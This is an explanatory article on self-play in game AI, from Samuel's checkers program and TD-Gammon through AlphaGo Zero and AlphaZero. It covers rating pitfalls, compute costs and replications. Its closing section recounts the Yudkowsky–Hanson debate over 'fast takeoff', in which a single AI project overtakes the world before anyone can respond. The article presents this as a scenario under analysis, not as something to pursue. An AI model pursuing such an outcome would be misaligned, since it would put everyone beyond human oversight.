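# Self-play and league training as precedents for fast AI capability gain without human data

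## Self-play and the measurement of skill before 2017

Self-play means training a game-playing program against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term to include past versions of the program as well as the current one. The idea goes back to the 1950s but became famous between 2017 and 2019, when DeepMind and OpenAI used it to build systems that reached or passed expert level at Go, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The fastest went from random moves to beating the best existing programs within hours.

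Some people take these systems as a sign that AI capability in general could rise sharply once it no longer depends on human examples. Others think games are too special a case to support that inference. Judging this requires knowing what each system started from and what the numbers used to track its progress measure.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic loop, in which the learner observes an input, produces an action, and receives a reward, a number indicating how good or bad the action was. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Unlike in supervised learning, the more common method, no teacher gives the right answer for each input. In a board game, the learner usually gets no reward until the game is over, and it then has to work out which of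 its many moves deserve the credit or the blame.

Most of the programs discussed here learn a policy, a value function, or both. A policy chooses actions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) writes it as p(a|s), the probability of playing move a in position s. A value function, v(s), estimates the result of the game from position s. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and there are no draws, a value of 0.2 means an estimated 60% chance of winning. A good value function makes the credit problem much easier. If a move drops the estimate from 0.2 to −0.5, it was probably a mistake, and the learner can correct it without waiting for the end of the game.

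This takes many games, and the choice of opponent matters as much as the number of games. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses whatever they try, so the reward is the same for their better and worse ideas. Playing only other beginners works only for a while. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits on average.

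Self-play solves both problems. The program can play itself continuously, and its opponent is always about as good as it is, because the opponent improves whenever the program does. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, call this a natural curriculum. The related term in their title, autocurriculum, refers to the sequence of increasingly hard tasks that arises when each side's progress creates a new problem for the other. Nobody has to design these tasks, but that also means nobody has checked that they cover everything a strong player should know.

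### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program in 1952 and demonstrated a learning version on television in 1956. As described in Samuel's 1959 paper, the program scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as mobility or control of the center. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. It learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, then adjusting the weights to bring the first score closer to the second.

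Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta, for self-play. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout the game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, assuming it was on the wrong track. After some 20 games, fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the 28th it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel put the learning time at 8 to 10 hours of machine play.

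The learning was erratic, though. Bad play by the opponent often misled the program, and a lucky win could pass poor weights on to Beta, so Samuel later required a majority of wins before any handover. The program also depended on a rule Samuel set by hand, that having more pieces is good. Samuel remarked that with the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play increasingly good "give-away" checkers. Samuel's second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported much stronger play, but the program still could not outplay masters.

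Backgammon gave self-play its first result at the top of a game. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM around 1990, is a neural network that takes in a backgammon position and puts out an estimate of the result, so it is a value function. It has no separate policy: it scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score, for both sides. After each move it changes its weights by the following rule, in which Y(t) is the estimate at move t and the sum runs over all moves k up to t:

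change in weights = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

The middle term, the change in the estimate from one move to the next, drives the learning. If the estimate rises, the earlier estimates were probably too low, and the rule raises them. ∇Y(k) is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k, α is a small number that sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction smaller for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

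The network began with random weights, and its first games ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers and play safe, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. According to Tesauro, the best network given only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. (The chapter *Applications and Case Studies* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook gives 300,000.) It was then about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

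For the versions that challenged the world's best players, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and later a short look-ahead. Version 1.0 lost to leading players by 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. The claim that TD-Gammon taught itself to play at master level therefore needs a qualification, because the network without expert knowledge played at an intermediate level.

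TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had "slotted", moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and accepting a high risk of a hit in return for a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers more highly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out each option many times with different dice, and splitting did better. This evidence was somewhat circular on its own, because the program was used to test its own choice of move. But a few top players then tried the split in tournaments and did well with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition.

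Tesauro attributed part of the program's success to the dice, because random rolls push the learner into positions it would never have chosen. In a game without chance, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### AlphaGo and its human games

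Go has no dice, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves. To build DeepMind's AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players, using 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time.

In the second stage, self-play, a copy of the imitation-trained network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The developers varied the opponents to keep the network from fitting itself too closely to one of them. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only by imitation.

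The third step was a value network, and there were too few human games to train it well. When the developers trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so 30 million positions amount to far fewer independent examples. Self-play could supply as many separate games as needed. With 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

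During games, AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search worked better when the network trained to imitate humans suggested moves, even though the self-trained policy was the stronger player, so the finished program still used the imitating network for this task. Silver and colleagues suppose that the imitating network did better because humans consider a varied range of good moves, while self-play had concentrated on the single best one.

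AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1, although experts had thought such a level was at least ten years away (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games.

### What a rating measures

Claims about the speed of such progress nearly always rest on a rating, most often Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Elo gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If player A leads player B by d points, then

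expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. With no lead, the expected score is 50%. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 64%. For 400 points the power of ten is exactly 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Silver and colleagues note that 230 points correspond to 79%, which fits the same formula. (Other systems use other scales: a point of TrueSkill, the rating that OpenAI used for its Dota 2 bots, is not worth a point of Elo.)

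The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so one could add 500 to every rating without changing any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and for a system in training, that pool often consists largely of earlier versions of itself. Suppose a system is updated ten times, and each new version beats the one before it 64% of the time. The last version is then rated about 1,000 points above the original, and the formula predicts that it will win 99.7% of their games. That prediction may be correct, but the two versions may never have played each other, and the gap in their ratings does not establish how the last version would do against a player outside the pool.

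Ratings also become less reliable when one player wins almost every game. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. If we treat those programs as one opponent, the formula gives AlphaGo a lead of about 1,080 points. One more loss would have reduced the lead to about 960. That single result would have changed the rating gap by 120 points, enough to indicate a clear difference in skill between near equals.

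A rating does not show how a player wins. A player might score 64% against an opponent through slightly better judgment throughout the game, or by being no better in ordinary play but having one trap that works in 28% of games. Both players would have the same rating, but the second would lose the advantage once somebody found the answer to the trap.

### Going round in circles

The Elo formula assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C by an even larger margin. Zhang and colleagues call games with this property transitive. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper, and a third always chooses scissors, all three finish a tournament with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest for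 every pair, although the same player in each pair wins every game.

Non-transitivity is a serious problem for naive self-play, in which each new version trains only to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next one scissors, and the one after that rock again. The training log shows every version beating its predecessor 100% of the time, yet after three rounds the program is back where it began. Most real games are less extreme. A chess grandmaster beats a beginner in any style, so there is real progress to be made, but cycles can still occur among players of similar strength.

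In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new player trains against the mixture of all past players instead of the latest one. If rock-paper-scissors again starts with rock, and each new player is the best reply to the mixture so far, with ties going to the reply that was not added last, the first twelve players are one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks and three papers, in that order. The additions still cycle, but the mixture, now four rocks, five papers and three scissors, gradually settles toward equal thirds.

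Exploitability, which measures how badly a player loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, falls along the way. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a program that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent who knows this wins every time. Against the mixture of twelve, an opponent's best move is paper, which beats the four rocks and loses to the three scissors, for an average gain of 1/12 per game. At equal thirds the gain is zero, and the players are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the mixtures in fictitious play always approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

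The guarantee has limits. It covers the mixture and not the newest player, who may be as easy to beat as ever. It lapses outside two-player zero-sum games, where Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever. It also assumes that each new player finds the true best reply, and a neural network finds at most a decent one. AlphaGo's random draw from past versions follows the same idea without meeting the conditions of the theorem. (AlphaStar later refined the draw, favoring opponents that the learner still found hard to beat.)

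For a game like Go, nobody can compute exploitability exactly. Researchers can only train an opponent to attack the program, and the opponent's results give a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. A program can therefore have the highest Elo rating in its pool and still lose badly to a kind of opponent that the pool never contained.

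### What people supply

Each of these programs learned by playing against itself, but each also relied on human input, which comes in several kinds that are easy to confuse.

The rules fix which moves are legal and who has won. A simulator is a program that applies the rules fast enough to play millions of games. Writing one for a board game takes almost no work. By contrast, Tesauro pointed out that a learner in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of past data to work with. Some programs also consult the rules while choosing a move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) states that the program AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it in its search to work out where a sequence of moves would lead.

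A shaped reward is extra reward that the designers choose to give for intermediate results, such as capturing a piece or gathering resources. It gives the learner information about what tends to lead to victory, and Samuel's fixed bonus for extra pieces did much the same. Scripts are behaviors written by hand, not learned by the program. Hand-made features are similar because they also contain playing knowledge that someone wrote down. Recorded games give the learner examples of how people played.

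| System | Rules and simulator | Guidance on the goal | Scripts and hand-made features | Recorded human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, with learned weights | Yes | Bonus for extra pieces | List of 38 features | For testing |
| TD-Gammon, raw board | Yes | Result only | None | None |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 and later | Yes | Result only | Neurogammon's features; a formula for doubling the stakes | None |
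| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Result only | Some board features | 30 million positions |

In the strict sense, "without human data" means only that the system learned from no recorded human games, as shown in the last column. A system can meet this standard whatever its entries in the other columns. OpenAI's Dota 2 bots met it, although they relied on a shaped reward and on scripts. AlphaStar did not, because it began by imitating recorded games.

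## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 to 2018

AlphaGo had first learned from human games. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In December 2017, the same DeepMind group presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training.

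These are the most often quoted figures for learning without human data. The training times mean little without details of the hardware used, and DeepMind's two AlphaZero papers give different values for some of them.

### How the training loop works

The original AlphaGo had separate networks for its policy and its value function. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes in the current position s together with the seven before it. It puts out a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, between −1 and +1. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

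1. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.
2. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, based on how many simulations went through each move. The program picks its move from these.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.
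4. The network trains on random positions from the latest 500,000 games. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network plays the next games.

The loop works because the search usually finds much better moves than the network does on its own. The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better predictions and finds even better moves. The original AlphaGo added its search only after the networks had finished training.

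Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that Facebook's replication of AlphaZero learned middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate, while opening moves lagged behind. They were testing whether the program would learn the endgame first and work backward. That order would be expected because the network starts out untrained, so the search at first gains information only when a simulation reaches the end of a game, where the rules supply the score.

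### The search rule and the loss, with an example

Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P(s,a) is the probability that the network assigns to the move, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P(s,a) and a low N(s,a), and it shrinks as N(s,a) grows. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this value in the averages for all the moves that led there.

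Suppose the network gives a probability of 70% to capturing a pawn and 30% to a quiet move, and k is 1. Of the first 15 simulations, 12 tried the capture, with an average value of 0.3, and 3 tried the quiet move, with an average of 0.2. The rule gives

capture: 0.3 + 0.7 × √15 / 13 = 0.51

quiet move: 0.2 + 0.3 × √15 / 4 = 0.49

so the next simulation tries the capture again. This time it runs into a reply that wins the game for the opponent, which counts as −1. The average for the capture drops to (12 × 0.3 − 1) / 13 = 0.2, and the scores become

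capture: 0.2 + 0.7 × √16 / 14 = 0.40

quiet move: 0.2 + 0.3 × √16 / 4 = 0.50

The quiet move gets the next simulation. The search will still return to the capture now and then as the quiet move collects visits. Braun (2026) explains the method with a similar case in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a pawn capture that allows a dangerous reply.

Say that after 100 simulations the capture has 25 visits and the quiet move has 75. Then π is (0.25, 0.75), while the network's p was (0.7, 0.3). Training reduces the following loss, in which θ stands for all the weights of the network:

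l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. After a win it would be 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. Here it is −(0.25 × log 0.7 + 0.75 × log 0.3), or 0.99 with natural logarithms, and its minimum, reached when p equals π, is 0.56. The third term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), and it keeps the network from fitting its training games too closely.

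Tesauro had warned that without dice a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds randomness to its training games. At the position where each search starts, random noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the move probabilities, so the program may try any legal move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one.

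### AlphaGo Zero's three days and forty days

The first AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, with two hours of thinking time for each side, as in the Seoul match.

A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues report a final Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, rated 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points.

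Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued in a blog post, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the method is stronger because it is no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In one experiment that supports this claim, the developers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. After both had trained for three days, the human-trained network still predicted professional moves more accurately, at 54% against 49%.

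The 100–0 result is weaker evidence for learning without human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and used handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

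Master, which started from human games, was rated 4,858, or 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. That is about three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over AlphaGo Lee. Leaving out the human games did no harm and probably some good, but most of the gain came from better networks and from using search during training.

AlphaGo Zero still had some human input besides the rules. Its developers knew that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so they turned each training example into eight. They also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, which is not counted in the three days of training.

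### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero does not use rotations and reflections, because a rotated or reflected chess position is not equivalent to the original. It also estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. The method is almost the same for Go, chess and shogi, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the training steps.

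AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under 2. The full runs lasted 9 hours in chess and 12 in shogi. AlphaZero played its training games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years.

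AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, or some 1,400 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero had played roughly 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish. It learned slowly per game, but training took only hours because thousands of chips played games at once.

AlphaZero also built on earlier research, using search settings that AlphaGo Zero's developers had already tuned. The four hours cover one successful run with a finished method and exclude the time spent developing the method.

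### Two papers with different numbers

The December 2017 paper was a preprint. A year later, *Science* published a revised version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. VentureBeat reported at the time that it had been revised for months in peer review. The training times for chess and shogi stayed the same, but the training times for Go and the match against Stockfish both changed considerably.

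| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Go: time to pass AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours (165,000 training steps) | 30 hours (74,000 steps) |
| Go: full run of 700,000 steps | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Chips that trained the network | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Go: wins against three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60% | 61% |
| Chess: result against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
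| Chess: thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |

The Go figures evidently come from two different runs. The later run completed about an eighth as many training steps per hour but passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps. Both ended at about the same strength relative to AlphaGo Zero. The eight-hour figure for Go comes from the preprint, and the peer-reviewed figure is almost four times as long.

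The first Stockfish match drew criticism from chess programmers. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that a fixed minute per move made the program's time management useless, since Stockfish normally spends more time on critical moves. He also pointed out that the version was a year old and that its 1 GB hash table, which stores positions the program has already analyzed, was far too small for the 64 threads it was running.

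The match in the 2018 paper addressed most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time, and it ran on 44 processor cores with a 32 GB hash table, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won again, and it also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book (a library of prepared first moves) by large margins.

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was smaller, however. With draws counted as half, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, or about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the second, or about 52 points. Some of the drop may reflect longer thinking time, which tends to produce more draws between strong programs. Still, AlphaZero went from random moves to Stockfish's level in four hours of training, then improved only modestly over the next five. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale,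 so the numbers may understate the difference in skill.

The hardware cannot be matched neutrally, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. But AlphaZero searched far fewer positions, about 60,000 per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the time.

### What the speed cost

DeepMind published how many chips AlphaZero used for self-play, but not how many AlphaGo Zero used. The "single machine with 4 TPUs" often cited for AlphaGo Zero is the hardware it used to play matches after training. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post, estimated the self-play hardware from the published figures. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take 500 million seconds, or nearly 6,000 days. Finishing them in three days would take about 2,000 TPUs. This assumes that each player ran on one TPU, and the estimate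 would be four times as high if each used four.

Other groups soon tested the method on different hardware. Tian and colleagues trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for 16 days, and it reached superhuman strength after 9. An earlier prototype won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, who had unlimited time to think. The replication confirmed that the method worked without DeepMind's code and that it needed a huge amount of computing.

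Volunteers replicated the work more slowly, running the Go program Leela Zero on many privately owned computers over several years. Its sister project for chess, Leela Chess Zero, began in early 2018 and first won the main computer chess championship in May 2019, against an improved version of Stockfish. With donated computer time, a similar method therefore took more than a year to reach the top of computer chess.

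Better methods then made a large difference. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. By Wu's estimate this took about 50 times less computing than ELF OpenGo, with 1.4 GPU-years against 74. (Wu also puts AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to three days on 5,000 chips. The 13 days in the *Science* paper would come to about 178.)

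One of KataGo's improvements addresses a basic weakness of the training loop. Each game supplies hundreds of positions at which the network can learn from the search, but only one result from which it can learn to predict who will win. KataGo therefore plays most of its moves after a quick search, which yields more game results. It does a full search on a quarter of the moves, and the network trains only on those.

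Wu also had the network predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If the network misjudges one corner and loses, it can use the ownership of the points to locate the mistake, which it can't do from the result alone. In shorter runs, Wu removed one improvement at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. The factors ranged from 1.25 to 1.65 and multiply to about 9. Techniques that could work in any game account for a factor of about 3.6, and those specific to Go for about 2.6. Wu thought 9 was probably too low, because several techniques helped more as training went on, and attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

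Some of the savings came from putting human knowledge back in, though KataGo still uses no human games. Besides predicting ownership, KataGo receives hand-made features, including one that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a tactic AlphaGo Zero took a long time to learn.

In chess, Braun trained a program from random play in two and a half days on a single computer with eight GPUs. The program played 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth of AlphaZero's number, and reached a rating of about 3,250. That rating is not comparable with AlphaZero's, because Braun's program faced a newer version of Stockfish limited to at most 200,000 positions per move, while the Stockfish that AlphaZero faced examined 60 million positions per second.

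| Run | Main hardware | Time | Chip-days | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 4 hours | 830 | Passed Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, Go (*Science*) | 5,000 TPUs | 30 hours | 6,250 | Passed AlphaGo Lee |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 9 days | 18,000 | Superhuman |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 513 | Passed ELF OpenGo |
| Braun's program, chess | 8 GPUs | 2.5 days | 20 | About 3,250 against a restricted Stockfish |

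The chips differ, so chip-days are only a rough guide to computing used, but the table shows that a longer run can use less computing. KataGo took twice as many days as ELF OpenGo and used less than a thirtieth of the chip-days. Within two years of AlphaGo Zero, better methods had reduced the computing needed for superhuman Go to an amount a small team could manage. The highest levels of play still required far more. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the original run.

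### Openings, ladders and sacrifices

Parts of AlphaGo Zero's development resembled a human player's. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It also rediscovered many joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have worked out over centuries.

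AlphaGo Zero did not keep playing all the corner sequences it learned. After 10 hours of training, the one it played most often contained a weak move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also use, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. Silver and colleagues could date these changes because they recorded how often each sequence appeared in the training games.

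AlphaZero likewise found the twelve most common human chess openings by itself and played them frequently during training. In shogi, however, it often chose one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* quotes a shogi enthusiast who found some of the games impenetrable. Players normally keep the king well protected, but in some games AlphaZero's king moved to the middle of the board and back to the corner before AlphaZero won.

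In chess, the most striking feature of AlphaZero's play was how readily it gave up material. In one of the ten games in the preprint, AlphaZero, playing White, offered a pawn on move 7, was two pawns down after 15 moves, and won on move 70. Stockfish at the time added up points for each piece and for other features that programmers had chosen, such as king safety. AlphaZero had no fixed piece values. It had learned only which positions tended to lead to wins, so it could give up material for an advantage that came much later.

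In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a stone far away can decide whether the chase succeeds. Human beginners learn ladders early because every move in the sequence is forced, but AlphaGo Zero, surprisingly, learned them only much later in its training.

Tian and colleagues examined this weakness with 100 ladder positions. Their program improved, got worse when they reduced the size of the training steps, and then recovered, but it never fully mastered ladders. Searching four times as much led to fewer mistakes but did not eliminate them. They suspect that this type of network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, has to memorize particular ladders because it cannot easily learn the general rule. The program still beat every professional it played, so the order in which people learn skills is a poor guide to which skills a self-taught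 program will have.

### What the developers tracked

The developers tracked progress mainly through ratings. For AlphaGo Zero, they played successive versions against each other and anchored the scale with AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They explain that without these results against humans, "self-play bias" would have inflated the ratings. They also tracked how often the network predicted professionals' moves, how well it predicted the results of professional games, and how often each corner sequence appeared. For AlphaZero, they recorded how often each opening appeared.

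Agreement with human moves is a useful measure of a Go program's improvement only up to a point. In ELF OpenGo, it leveled off at about 46% after a twelfth of the training, while the program kept getting stronger.

To avoid getting worse, AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network against the best one so far, and used the new one for self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A network that was only as strong as the current best would pass by chance about once in 40 tries. But the test also rejected most small improvements, since a network with a true winning rate of 52% would pass only about one time in nine. And because each new network played only the current best, the test could not rule out cycles, in which a network beats its predecessor but loses to an earlier one.

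AlphaZero dropped the rule that a new network had to pass a test before replacing the old one, and always used the latest network. Tian and colleagues trained a small network for 12 hours with each method, and the one trained AlphaZero's way won all 100 games against the other, probably because self-play never had to wait for a test. Wu nevertheless brought back a milder test for KataGo, in which a new network has to win at least half of 200 games.

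DeepMind reported smooth learning for AlphaGo Zero and consistent results across repeated runs of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo's progress was less steady. Its strength against fixed opponents rose overall but varied widely between versions. The usual self-play rating, which compares each version with the one just before it, climbed fairly consistently. A rating based on a tournament among all the saved versions showed a loss of skill about a quarter of the way through training that did not appear in the usual rating.

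The usual rating also depended on how often the researchers sampled versions of the program. In the same run, comparing versions 25,000 training steps apart gave a higher final rating than comparing versions 50,000 steps apart. The results against Stockfish and AlphaGo Lee are better evidence of the speed of improvement, because those opponents were not part of the self-play.

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero faced an opponent trained to find its weaknesses, so their match records don't measure how exploitable they were. Researchers later trained such opponents against KataGo and beat it. Other researchers examined AlphaZero's network for the chess concepts it had learned.

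## The dispute over AlphaGo Zero and fast takeoff

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about how suddenly AI might become powerful. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. They began on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project with a good general method might overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond, a scenario now called fast takeoff, or "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve gradually, with many companies contributing many parts.

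Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow much faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else combined across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. AlphaGo Zero had surpassed everyone else at one task, and the two men disagreed about how much that proved.

### What each side expected

Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet humans can do vastly more, so a modest change in design (which he and Hanson called "architecture") can apparently bring a large gain in many tasks at once. Hanson replied that this was probably a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. In AI, he expected most of the value to lie in domain-specific knowledge and in specialized components that companies would build for each other.

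Hanson calls this a question of "lumpiness", meaning how much of the total progress comes in a few big steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he explains why lumpiness affects what people should do now. If human-level AI is expected in 200 years but depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year and about a 5% chance within ten years. That may be enough to justify preparing immediately.

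Now suppose it takes 100 successive steps that average two years each. The expected total is still 200 years. But if the steps' lengths vary independently, each in the same way as the wait for the single breakthrough, the total will typically differ from that by only about 20 years, and the chance of finishing within ten is practically zero. Then people can reasonably wait until they know what the systems look like.

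### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence for his side. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

AlphaGo Zero was a simple program, with one neural network and no handcrafted features. Hanson had doubted that architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge, but DeepMind's own tests support Yudkowsky on this point, since two changes to the network's design were worth about 600 Elo points each. Yudkowsky also wrote that the program used 4 TPUs, but that figure leaves out the training hardware, so the project may have been very large even though the program was simple.

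AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge of Go and played better than earlier versions. Players had spent centuries developing corner sequences and tactics, and Yudkowsky read Hanson as saying that this kind of knowledge would prevent rapid gains. Yudkowsky had said during the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought the result supported this. The comparison with AlphaGo Master showed that most of the improvement came from changes other than discarding human knowledge. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that human games be unnecessary, which AlphaGo Zero showed.

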